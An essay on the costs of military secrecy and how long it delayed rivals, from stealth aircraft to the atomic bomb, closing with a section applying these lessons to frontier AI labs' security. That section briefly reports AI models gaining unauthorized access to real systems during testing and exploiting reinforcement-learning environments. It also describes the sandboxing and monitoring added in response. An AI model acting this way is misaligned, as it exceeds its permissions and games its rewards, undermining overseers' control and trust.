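A high-level clearance could cost tens of thousands of dollars per employee, and the wait for it cost money too. If a hypothetical company hired 1,000 people who each waited eight weeks, it would pay a total of about 154 years of salary before they could work on the aircraft. Some could do other work while they waited, but a company that wins a huge secret contract may not have much else for them to do.

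Westwick also writes that classification put a barrier between the B-2's design offices and the shop floor. This is surprising, because elsewhere he credits both companies with keeping designers and production staff in constant contact. Perhaps the barrier was a problem on parts of the B-2 program, which had thousands more workers than Lockheed's small projects. It would have mattered a good deal, because some radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. A Lockheed manager said it was as if they had a metabolism. Machinists who worked with these materials every day would have known things about them that designers couldn't learn from drawings.

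Secrecy also hid the finished F-117 from people who might have had to plan a war around it. The aircraft first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the United States did not tell Britain, its closest ally, until late 1985, or the public until November 1988. For about two years, British officers preparing for a war in Europe could not have counted on the aircraft best able to get past Soviet radar. Neither could American commanders without access to the program.

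Until the public announcement, pilots flew the F-117 only at night from a remote airfield in Nevada. Afterward they could fly by day and train more easily with other units. The aircraft first saw combat in Panama in December 1989, a year after the announcement, so its combat record doesn't show what problems would have arisen if it had fought alongside commanders who had never heard of it. By the Gulf War in 1991, planners knew about it and used it very effectively.

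Israeli officials who wanted to use a secret weapon complained more directly. An opinion piece in Airforce Technology reports that Israel kept the aircraft it used to attack enemy networks in Lebanon in 2006 separate from the rest of its air force. Military officials thought the aircraft would be much more effective once they were connected to the other forces. After Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear site, the defense ministry's Pinchas Buchris said he had to find a way to explain these capabilities to other people. He also noted that Israel, unlike the United States, left its universities out of such work. The article doesn't include an estimate of how many missions or months were lost because of the separation.

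### The Navy's A-12

The Navy wanted its own stealth aircraft, and in 1984 the Pentagon told it to develop the A-12, a carrier attack aircraft, and have it operational by 1994. The A-12 was a special access program from the start, according to a review excerpted by The Black Vault. Two teams competed for the main development contract, which McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won in January 1988. The losing team included Northrop, which was already building the B-2.

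Three years later Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled the aircraft before it had flown. It was 8,000 pounds overweight and at least 18 months late. The Navy expected the contractors to exceed the contract's $4.8 billion ceiling by $2.7 billion, according to GAO. In July 1991, seven years after the original order, the Navy began studying concepts for a replacement.

The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court keeps alive Boeing and General Dynamics suit* (2011) reports that the contractors argued the government had known the aircraft would be too heavy but had not given them stealth data from other programs in time to fix it. If that is true, secrecy between the Air Force and the Navy's contractors helped end a major American weapons program. According to Midpage's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. United States*, the companies asked for another $1.401 billion in 1990, partly on these grounds.

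The contractors had a reasonable legal argument. A government agency may not withhold information that is vital to a contract and hard for the contractor to discover, according to the Supreme Court's opinion, printed by FindLaw. But it was difficult to prove what the agency knew, because the relevant designs and manufacturing methods came from the F-117 and the B-2, which were among the government's most closely guarded secrets. The trial court allowed some cautious inquiry until the acting secretary of the Air Force, Merrill McPeak, warned that it was endangering secret programs, Courthouse News reports.

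The trial court at first ruled for the contractors on the cancellation and in 1996 ordered the government to pay them $1.2 billion. An appeals court sent the case back in 1999 and let the trial court decide whether to reopen the question of withheld knowledge, according to Holland & Knight (1999). The appeals court later upheld a judgment that the companies had defaulted, according to the Justice Department's *Appeals Court Affirms Government’s Default Termination of Navy Contract*.

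In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. It held that if state secrets prevent a court from hearing a valid defense, the court should leave both sides where they were when they filed suit (SCOTUSblog, *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*). The companies never had to show that the missing data would have saved the aircraft, nor the government to show otherwise, so the claim remained unproven after two decades in court.

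The contractors also had problems that are easier to document. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) draws on an inquiry by Chester Paul Beach, the Navy's deputy general counsel. Officials thought the biggest problem was making the aircraft from advanced composites, with which the two companies had too little experience. Knowing how Northrop built the B-2 might have helped them, so this finding is consistent with the contractors' claim but doesn't prove it.

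General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, the partners on the A-12, did not share everything they knew with each other. They were competing to build the Air Force's next fighter, General Dynamics with Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas with Northrop. A Pentagon analyst said both had technologies that could have helped the A-12 but would not share them. This was commercial secrecy, and it would have continued even if the Air Force had opened all its stealth files.

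The contract was unsuitable too. It fixed the price of an aircraft that nobody yet knew how to build, and the schedule allowed nine months from design to assembly, compared with the usual 14. The government made payments as the work progressed and would have paid the companies less if they admitted to an overrun, so they had good reason to stay optimistic even if everyone around them had a clearance.

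Secrecy did more obvious harm to oversight. Officials working for Cheney and the secretary of the Navy had no access to the program, and staff passed on information by word of mouth instead of through the standard reports. In March 1990 Gary Christle, an independent cost analyst at the Pentagon, gained access to the A-12's classified data and concluded a day later that the program was $1 billion over budget and a year behind schedule.

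However, others inside the system had already given similar warnings. In 1989, a Navy analyst predicted an overrun of as much as $200 million, but the Navy's program manager replaced the estimate with a lower one. In October of that year, the Pentagon's comptroller warned that the A-12 was two years late and $500 million over its ceiling, but officials shelved the warning. Christle's boss dismissed him as a "new kid on the block." On April 26, 1990, Cheney assured Congress that the program was doing well. The contractors officially admitted to severe delays and overruns on June 1.

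For most of the roughly eight months between the comptroller's warning and that admission, the people with the power to act could have known the truth. Secrecy made it easier to ignore the analysts, because few others could confirm what they said, but managers who did not want to hear bad news caused most of the damage. Given the inquiry's findings, stealth data alone probably would not have saved the A-12 either. It might have reduced the aircraft's weight, but it would not have fixed the contract or made the partners trust each other.

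### Space systems that operators and allies could not see

Secrecy has also kept users out of American military space programs. In 2021 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of the Air Force's space forces, said the Pentagon overclassified to a ridiculous degree. Many space systems sat in special access programs, so an officer could run an operation that depended on satellites without knowing about a system that might have protected them.

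Secrecy makes planning with allies harder, because each ally may have permission to see different things. Austin Long, a Pentagon strategist interviewed by International Security (2021), asked how countries can plan together if only some of them know what a sensitive system does. He thought the few that know could write plans for the others to carry out, but that this would be very challenging. Officers who receive such a plan cannot easily suggest a better use for a system they do not understand, or warn that it will interfere with one of their own systems.

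To decide whether hiding a capability is worth that trouble, Long and Brendan Greene suggest asking whether a country has other ways to do the same job, and how quickly an enemy could fix the weakness that the capability exploits. If a method of disrupting an enemy satellite relies on a software flaw that the enemy could correct in an afternoon, even a little disclosure could make the method worthless. If the enemy would need ten years to build a different satellite, the United States can tell its own operators and allies much more.

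At the end of 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a new classification policy for space programs. John Plumb, the Pentagon's head of space policy, announced it in January 2024 and said it replaced rules that were about 20 years old. The policy set minimum classification levels and allowed the armed services to move programs out of special access, for example to ordinary Top Secret. More American operators could then learn about them. Plumb hoped the change would eventually make sharing information with allies and industry easier.

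The policy is classified, so outsiders cannot easily check how many programs have moved. In September 2025 the United States and Britain carried out their first coordinated satellite maneuver, in which an American satellite moved to inspect a British military communications satellite. The maneuver is a sign of closer cooperation, but Britain already had better access to American secrets than most allies, and the two countries might have done it under the old rules. For other allies, a lower classification level is only the first step, because a program can leave special access and still carry a marking that forbids Americans to show it to any foreigner.

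## How much time secrecy took from rivals

The United States did not tell Britain about the F-117 until late 1985. The Soviet Union had known since 1975 that the Americans were working on stealth aircraft, yet it never put one into service. The date a secret gets out is therefore a poor guide to how long secrecy delayed a rival. Historians can usually find out when a rival matched the leader, but they have to guess when it would have done so if the leader had published everything.

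### The graphite result of 1940

In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and withheld the result from publication. It is the strongest candidate for a single withheld result that delayed a rival by years.

A reactor keeps running because each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which split other atoms. In natural uranium, the neutrons come out too fast to split enough atoms, so a reactor that uses it needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Physicists had two main candidates, heavy water and graphite. Heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen, absorbs very few neutrons but was extremely scarce. Companies sold graphite, a form of carbon, by the ton, but nobody was sure that it absorbed few enough neutrons.

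Physicists measure an atom's neutron absorption in millibarns, as the size of the target it presents to a neutron. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a figure of about 3.2 millibarns for pure carbon. Boron's figure is roughly 200,000 times larger, so one boron atom among a million carbon atoms makes graphite absorb about a fifth more neutrons.

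The government's uranium committee had recommended buying four tons of graphite for this measurement, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the project's official account. Anderson and Fermi got 3.0 millibarns. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number, and Fermi lost his temper. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually sided with Szilard.

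In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen did a similar experiment in Heidelberg, using graphite from the German company Siemens. They put a neutron source inside a ball of graphite bricks and measured how far the neutrons spread. Neutrons travel less far when the graphite absorbs more of them. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, gives Bothe's distance as about 35 centimeters and the correct one as about 50. Bothe calculated that the absorption of carbon itself was 7.5 millibarns. This was just under 7.8, the most a reactor could tolerate according to a colleague's calculation, so Bothe advised against graphite. German physicists turned to heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway and never got enough of it.

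Weart thought that publishing Fermi's number could conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans could have concluded from it that an impurity in their graphite was absorbing the neutrons.

But the Germans found the impurity themselves. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, detected boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941, three months after Bothe's experiment. When the German army reviewed the uranium project in February 1942, it acknowledged the boron in its report but still rejected graphite, because it considered purer carbon "practically impossible" to make.

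Park and colleagues think the army was right about what German industry could do. Heat could drive most of the metals out of graphite but not the boron, so a manufacturer had to start with coke that contained very little boron. The Americans found such coke in Pennsylvania. Siemens had reportedly used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940, three months before Fermi's measurement, and by 1941 Germany was short of coke even for steel.

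In *Nazis and the Bomb*, Walker also rejects the story that Bothe's mistake decided the matter. The Norwegian plant seemed able to supply the heavy water for the first stage fairly cheaply. In the winter of 1941–42, the army asked its scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. They answered that the weapons would take a lot of money and a long time, and the army kept the work at laboratory scale.

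The army's review is the best evidence in this dispute because it shows that officials rejected graphite after they knew about the boron in it. It doesn't show what they would have done if they had known in 1940, when Germany was winning the war and would have had nearly two more years to look for clean material. By March 1942 Hanle had found a sugar with almost no boron, though making hundreds of tons of graphite from sugar would have been extremely expensive.

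German secrecy may have done as much harm as American secrecy. The army passed reports between laboratories on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's result. Park and colleagues calculate that if he had known of it and had used a better value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, he could have arrived at 5.0 millibarns, close to the 4.9 that the Manhattan Project used.

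The withheld number may have kept German reactor research on a harder path for a year or so. It probably did not delay a German bomb, since the government never paid for the factories that a bomb required. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes a study Katja Grace did for the institute. She similarly thought that Szilard's efforts had probably slowed the German project, but that this might not have mattered much because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons.

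Britain was hurt too. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that British physicists had also rejected graphite and that the Americans later corrected them.

### How two rivals learned about plutonium

In late May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he was thinking of publishing. Turner had worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which should split as uranium-235 does. Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back.

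Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached the same conclusion in Germany that July, about two months later, drawing on papers from Britain, Denmark, France and the United States. Ord writes that the Soviets did not learn of plutonium's value for a bomb until their spies reported it in 1943, so the secret held against them for nearly three years.

Even those three years probably overstate the delay. The Soviet government had given uranium research a low priority after the German invasion of 1941, so its physicists could have done little with Turner's idea at the time. They had also overlooked a June 1940 article in which two Berkeley physicists described the step that leads to plutonium. Its publication dismayed British scientists. American censorship then tightened, and the Berkeley group's letters on plutonium itself stayed unpublished until after the war, according to a book review in Inference.

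Secrecy might have delayed rivals longer if it had started earlier. In March 1939 only two groups, one in Paris and one at Columbia, were measuring how many neutrons uranium releases when it splits. Szilard asked the French group to delay publishing, but they published, and within weeks scientists in Germany and Britain had alerted their governments. If the French had agreed, both governments might have started work later. But the delay might have been only a few months, because Fermi, Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie had all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of each other.

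### Georgy Flerov and the missing papers

The American censorship also led a Soviet physicist to infer that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb. Around the start of 1942, Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. He found almost nothing on fission, and the Americans who used to write about it had stopped publishing on it. He wrote to Stalin in April.

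Ord dates this inference to 1940, which seems too early, because American journals printed fission papers until the middle of that year.

Soviet spies had also warned the government, reporting on British plans for a bomb in the autumn of 1941. The government restarted uranium research in September 1942, and nobody can say how much Flerov's letter contributed. The missing papers may have helped persuade the government to try to build a bomb, though they gave Flerov no help with building one. The Americans could have hidden their interest better if they had kept publishing harmless papers on fission, but writing them would have taken time.

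### What spying saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. That was much sooner than most American officials expected. Groves had thought the monopoly might last as long as 20 years, and in July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) describes the work of a committee of Chicago scientists, led by the physicist James Franck, whose estimate was closer. The committee warned in June 1945 that the Russians could retrace American steps within a few years even if the United States tried to hide everything.

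Spies helped the Soviets in two ways. In 1943 their reports led Soviet physicists to correct a serious mistake. The physicists had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, and had concluded that such a reactor needed enriched uranium, which they could not make. When they learned that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they reconsidered and almost immediately thought of placing lumps of uranium in a lattice. Then in June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it.

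The congressional committee on atomic energy estimated in 1951 that spying had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviets could have built a bomb without spying by 1951 or 1952. In September 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than their earlier copy of the American bomb. This fits the earlier of Holloway's two dates, though the designers had by then learned a good deal from the copy.

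These estimates give a rough idea of how much secrecy without leaks would have slowed the Soviet project. The project took almost seven years from the order of September 1942 to the first test. If it would have taken one and a half to three years longer without leaks, perfect secrecy would have reduced its speed by 18 to 30 percent. The actual secrecy slowed it far less, because the Soviets had the design four years before they could use it.

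The Soviets spent those four years building an industry, including reactors that no stolen document could have replaced. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, and in 1943 they had only a couple of tonnes. They started a small experimental reactor in December 1946 and a large one for making plutonium in June 1948, and then they had to extract the plutonium. The Manhattan Project likewise spent two thirds of its budget on construction and about 8 percent on all its scientific work. Money is an imperfect guide to time, though, because good physicists were scarce but fairly cheap.

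Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, said that uranium captured in Germany had brought the first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. If American troops had removed that uranium first, they might have delayed the Soviet Union nearly as much as catching Fuchs would have.

By bombing Hiroshima, the Americans had also revealed perhaps their most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb could work. Until then, any government that paid for a bomb project risked spending a fortune on nothing. The Soviets greatly expanded their project immediately afterward.

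A few days later the Americans published the Smyth Report, partly to make clear what scientists were allowed to say. Soviet readers compared two editions sentence by sentence, noticed that the second omitted a remark about a problem that can shut down a reactor, and concluded that the problem was important.

### Hydrogen bombs in other countries

The Defense Science Board's 1970 Task Force argued that secrecy delays rivals very little. The United States and the Soviet Union had both guarded their technical secrets with elaborate and costly measures, yet Britain and China were not "long delayed" in developing hydrogen weapons.

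A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse in a second stage. The hard part is compressing the second stage before the first blows it apart. In early 1951, Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way to do this with the first stage's radiation, and the American government kept the method secret for decades.

| Country | First atomic test | First successful two-stage hydrogen test | Interval (years) |
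|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |

China developed a hydrogen bomb remarkably soon after its first atomic test, which supports the Task Force. But the Chinese had begun work on the hydrogen bomb before that test, and unlike the Americans, they knew from the start that one was possible. They might have needed even less time if they had been able to read the American reports, so the short interval shows only that secrecy could not have delayed them very long.

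The Task Force did not mention France, which had tested its own hydrogen bomb two years before the report. French physicists had good universities and modern computers, but they took longer than the Americans had. Some participants say the French did not settle on the right method until 1967, when a hint from a British weapons scientist confirmed it. President de Gaulle also did not press hard for the bomb until the mid-1960s, so secrecy can explain only part of the delay.

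The Task Force thought that secrecy worked better against "restrained friends" and incompetents than against determined adversaries. France fits the first description. If American secrecy delayed the French by two or three years, it did little for American security, because Washington's main worry was the Soviet Union, which had tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955.

### The long American lead in stealth

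In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, Brow (2017) compares early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth, and finds that the advantage in stealth lasted longest. He treats security as only one of four possible causes, along with the political situation, a country's scientific and industrial resources, and how well its armed forces fit the technology into their plans.

The length of the lead depends on which aircraft are compared. The F-117 entered service in 1983, 34 years before China's J-20 fighter, which entered service in 2017. Russia's Su-57 followed in 2020. But the J-20 is a much more capable fighter than the F-117. Its closest American equivalent is the F-22, which entered service in 2005, so by that comparison China was about 12 years behind. No rival had a bomber like the B-2 in service by 2025, more than 30 years after the US Air Force received its first one.

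According to Westwick, the Soviets learned of the program within a year of the first studies, mostly by reading trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*.

Soviet analysts did not learn the details of the B-2 from leaks. Published estimates of its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an aircraft reflects radar, ranged from 5 square meters to a millionth of a square meter. The CIA did not entirely mind such leaks, because the analysts could not tell which numbers were accurate.

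The details mattered a great deal, because the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft varies only with the fourth root of its cross-section:

detection distance ∝ (radar cross-section)^(1/4)

The Pentagon wanted to cut the radar detection distance to a tenth, which meant cutting the radar cross-section by a factor of 10,000. A rival that learned only enough to cut the cross-section by a factor of 100 would have reduced the distance to about a third, roughly three times the Pentagon's target.

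Still, secrecy about details can hardly explain a lag of three decades. The Soviet military was not interested in applying its own scientist's theory to aircraft. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Russia spent very little on new fighters for the next decade. China's aircraft industry in the 1980s was still building versions of Soviet designs from the 1950s. Neither country would have had a stealth fighter in 1990 even if Lockheed had published its drawings. The United States also kept developing new stealth aircraft, from the F-117 to the B-2 and the F-22, and the Task Force had warned that a lead would not last unless each advance led to another.

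### Ufimtsev's published theory

Ufimtsev's theory of radar scattering, which greatly helped American designers, appeared in Russian in 1962, and the US Air Force translated it in 1971. Engineers could already calculate the radar echo from a flat surface, but their formulas were inaccurate near edges, where the waves bend. Ufimtsev worked out how to add the effect of the extra electric currents along edges. With his method, a computer could predict the echo of a complicated shape much more accurately before anyone built a model.

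Ben Rich credited the theory with helping Lockheed shape its first stealth aircraft, though Westwick thinks Northrop's engineers made better use of it. Both companies were ready to use it. Universities in Michigan and Ohio had done much of the Air Force's earlier research on radar scattering, and Northrop had set up its own group of radar physicists in the early 1960s. These researchers could see that an obscure Russian text solved a problem they had been struggling with.

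The Soviet Union would probably have slowed American work on stealth somewhat if it had classified Ufimtsev's theory, but nobody knows by how much. American physicists were working on the same problem, and Ufimtsev had been reading their unclassified papers.

So publication can help a rival a lot if the rival has the money to develop the work and people who understand it. This complicates the case both for and against secrecy, because a government has the most to lose by publishing when its rival is strong, but a strong rival is also the most likely to make the discovery itself.

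### Why designs are hard to copy

In a 2019 article in *International Security*, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that China had not caught up with American military technology, despite years of reverse engineering and computer theft, because modern weapons have become too complicated to copy easily. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A country that wants to copy one needs factories, laboratories and test ranges nearly as good as the original maker's. It also needs tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down.

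Britain built the battleship *Dreadnought* in great secrecy and commissioned it in December 1906, but Germany had a comparable ship in service less than three years later. German shipyards already knew how to make the guns, armor and engines. China, by contrast, began with a much weaker aircraft industry and had far more to learn.

Cases in which a rival obtained the actual machine are a better test, because secrecy about the design then explains little of the remaining delay. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviets kept them. Stalin ordered a copy in 1945. Although the engineers could measure every part, the work took about two years, and the copy flew in May 1947.

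China took much longer with jet engines. In the early 1990s it began buying Russian fighters, so its engineers could take the engines apart. More than 20 years later, the first J-20 fighters still flew with Russian engines. The engineers could not learn from a disassembled engine how to grow the metal crystals in its turbine blades or how to make thousands of blades equally good. Kelly Johnson made the same point about the SR-71's titanium.

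However, manufacturing skill and secrecy are hard to separate completely. Russia sold engines but kept secret how it made the hottest parts. People can also take tacit knowledge to another country. Noshir Gowadia, who had worked on the B-2's propulsion system, went to China and helped design a cruise missile exhaust nozzle that would be harder to detect. An American court sentenced him to 32 years in prison in 2011. Rules that restrict where such engineers may work are a form of secrecy, and they may deny a rival more than classifying many more drawings would.

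Computer theft has also been extensive. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman living in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to helping hackers in China steal data on American military aircraft, including the C-17 transport. Gilli and Gilli are right that such thefts were not enough for China to build an equally good aircraft right away. But China might have taken longer without them, and the evidence Gilli and Gilli present does not show how much time the thefts saved.

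China's progress since the article also makes the American lead look less secure. By 2025 outside estimates put the J-20 fleet at around 300 aircraft, with Chinese engines in the newer ones. In December 2024 two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft were seen flying on the same day. Three months later the United States announced its next fighter, the F-47, and said experimental versions had been flying for years. Nobody without access to both programs can tell from photographs which country is ahead, or whether stolen data played any part.

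### A wartime secret that held for three years

Secrecy has worked best in wars short enough for a temporary delay to matter. In February 1940 two British physicists built a powerful cavity magnetron, a device that generates radio waves about 10 centimeters long. Radar sets that used it could fit in an aircraft and detect a surfaced submarine. Germany did not obtain one until February 1943, when a British bomber crashed near Rotterdam. German submarines carried receivers that could detect older radar but not the new kind, and suitable receivers did not reach them until that autumn, after they had suffered heavy losses.

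This secrecy did not slow Britain much, because Britain gave the magnetron to the Americans in September 1940 and a large laboratory in Massachusetts improved it.

But even in this case, two Soviet engineers published a similar magnetron in 1940, and German researchers had worked on related devices in the 1930s before losing interest. Germany did not have centimeter-wave radar in aircraft until early 1945, about five years after the British invention. Britain took about three years to do the same. If Germany could have matched that pace had the British design been public, secrecy slowed it by at most 40 percent, and German neglect probably accounts for some of that.

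### Estimates of the delay

The last column of the table is a judgment, not a measurement.

| Secret | When a rival learned or found it | When a rival matched the result | Likely delay from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon's low absorption, 1940 | Germany found the boron in April 1941 | Germany never ran a reactor | About a year for reactor research, probably none for a bomb |
| Plutonium as a bomb material, 1940 | Germany in July 1940, Soviet Union in 1943 | Soviet Union, 1949 | Two months for Germany, unclear for the Soviet Union |
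| Plutonium bomb design, 1945 | Soviet Union, June 1945 | August 1949 | Very little, but 1.5 to 3 years if nobody had spied |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, 1951 | France, about 1967 | August 1968 | Perhaps 2 or 3 years |
| Stealth aircraft, 1970s | Soviet Union knew of the program by 1975 | China, 2017 | Unknown, probably a small part of the lead |
| Cavity magnetron, 1940 | Germany, February 1943 | About 1945 | Up to 2 years |

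This small sample leans toward famous secrets that got out. A secret that worked perfectly might never appear in a table like this, because the rival would not know what it had missed. Gross's evidence on wartime patents and GCHQ's head start in cryptography suggest that secrets can hold for longer than the one year the Task Force was willing to rely on. But historians may overstate the effect of secrecy by crediting it with delays that came from poverty or lack of interest.

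If a rival would need ten years to build a weapon with the leader's results, a six-month delay means a denial of about 5 percent, and a two-year delay means about 17 percent. Most peacetime cases probably fall in or below that range. Denial could reach 30 percent for a bomb design that no spy obtained and perhaps 40 percent for a single device in a short war, but it was close to zero when the rival already had the idea or could not build the weapon anyway.

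## Whether the military record applies to frontier AI labs

Some people who worry about dangerous AI hope that the leading lab will spend part of its lead on safety. If a frontier AI lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, is six months ahead, it could spend three months testing a model and fixing its faults and still be in front. The lab could gain that lead by developing models faster or by making it harder for rivals to catch up. Secrecy is attractive because it doesn't require the lab to build more powerful models sooner, but it lengthens the lead only if it slows rivals more than it slows the lab.

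Safety researchers also have to be able to use the time. Suppose secrecy extends a four-month lead to five months but slows safety research by 25 percent. The lab then gets 3.75 months' worth of safety work out of its lead, less than the four it would have gotten without secrecy. This could easily happen, because much safety research consists of experiments on the newest model, and strict security limits who may run them.

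Defenders of secrecy worry most about theft. AI Lab Watch, a blog about AI companies' safety practices, argues that if a rival can immediately steal a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't put much effort into safety without losing the race. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends strong protection for a lab's critical software if AI becomes able to rapidly improve itself to a catastrophic level. It also recommends that labs quickly tell their home governments about such dangers, so it does not support keeping them secret from the officials who oversee the labs.

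### What a lab can restrict

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. A lab also has methods, such as a better way to train a model or choose its data. The table separates four restrictions that people often call "security" or "secrecy".

| What the lab restricts | Who loses access | How this could slow the lab |
|---|---|---|
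| Weights | Researchers who want to copy or freely examine a model | Waits for permission, fewer experiments |
| Methods, hidden from outsiders | Academics and other companies | Fewer outside corrections and follow-on inventions |
| Methods, divided among staff | The lab's own researchers | Repeated work and missed connections |
| Finished models | Customers and outside testers | Less revenue, faults found later |

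Limiting which staff know which methods probably slows a lab most, and guarding the weights least. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reaches a similar view. A lab can keep weights on a few servers, but methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so protecting them means restricting much more of the staff's daily work. The study notes that a lab could reasonably guard its weights strictly and its methods more loosely. This resembles the Pentagon task force's advice to open the research and guard the designs, except that the lab could still hide its research from outsiders.

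### Publication at Google DeepMind and "tents" at OpenAI

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and investors later worried that Google had given up its early lead. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One DeepMind researcher said they could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers today.

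The transformer is the closest AI parallel to Ufimtsev's theory of radar scattering, because in both cases a rival made excellent use of a published idea. But Google did use the transformer itself, and it could also read what thousands of outsiders did with it. Nobody knows how far Google would have got if it had kept the transformer secret, or how soon someone else would have thought of it.

An embargo should slow DeepMind only a little. Its own researchers can use a result while they wait to publish it, much as American physicists kept sharing their fission results with each other in 1940. The lab may lose some people who want public credit for their work. Outside researchers also have to wait to correct mistakes or build on the method.

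According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocks some papers completely, including comparisons that make its Gemini models look bad. Hiding an unflattering comparison protects a weakness from criticism without leaving rivals any less to copy. Reagan's classification order forbade officials to use secrecy this way, but companies have no such rule.

OpenAI also restricts its own staff to projects they have permission to work on, a practice called "information tenting", according to The Decoder. While the company was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection, and uses biometric checks to control access.

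These details come from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE (2025) and OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* say OpenAI tightened its rules faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building that model partly by copying. OpenAI had already finished o1 by then, so tents did not prevent a major advance. But as with Lockheed's stealth aircraft, this doesn't show how soon OpenAI would have finished o1 without the tents.

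### Containment is a different cost

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading lab, paused work for security reasons. Much of the security work was for containment, which means keeping a model away from systems it should not touch, and had little to do with keeping the model from rivals. Counting every delay as an effect of secrecy would therefore greatly overstate how much secrecy slows the labs.

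Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several of these delays. In April the company began a security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training for a while, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

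Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, for about a month. The company flagged more than 10 percent of those in use because models could cheat on them or they were broken. An open lab would have needed this quality control just as much.

On July 30 Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside testing. It paused some security tests and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems where models run. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has added monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes and automatically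 pause a model's activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

Some measures both protect against theft and help contain a model. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for a thief to send weights out and for a model to reach the internet. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* likewise puts theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models under one heading. A lab that needs to block outgoing traffic for containment gets part of its protection against theft without slowing itself further.

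Much of the April work was also temporary. If it had taken up a tenth of a lab's research effort for three months, the lab would have lost about nine days of progress in total. Under a rule that slowed all its research by a tenth, the lab would lose 36 days every year.

### Estimates of what strict security would cost

RAND defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. The first should stop amateurs with up to $1,000 and a few days. The fifth should plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the levels to research methods.

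- The first two levels mostly require good ordinary security and should slow a lab very little.
- The third adds formal compartments, screening of new staff and a ban on personal devices for AI research, and employees would start to notice the constraints.
- The fourth requires two people to be present for the most sensitive work, restricts foreign travel and makes staff report certain relationships.
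- At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret compartments, and some staff might have to live on site.

The study acknowledges that the last rule would be especially hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Although Los Alamos was fenced off and had spies inside it, Oppenheimer's colloquium let scientists hear about other groups' problems. A lab at the fifth level would not allow such discussions of its most valuable methods.

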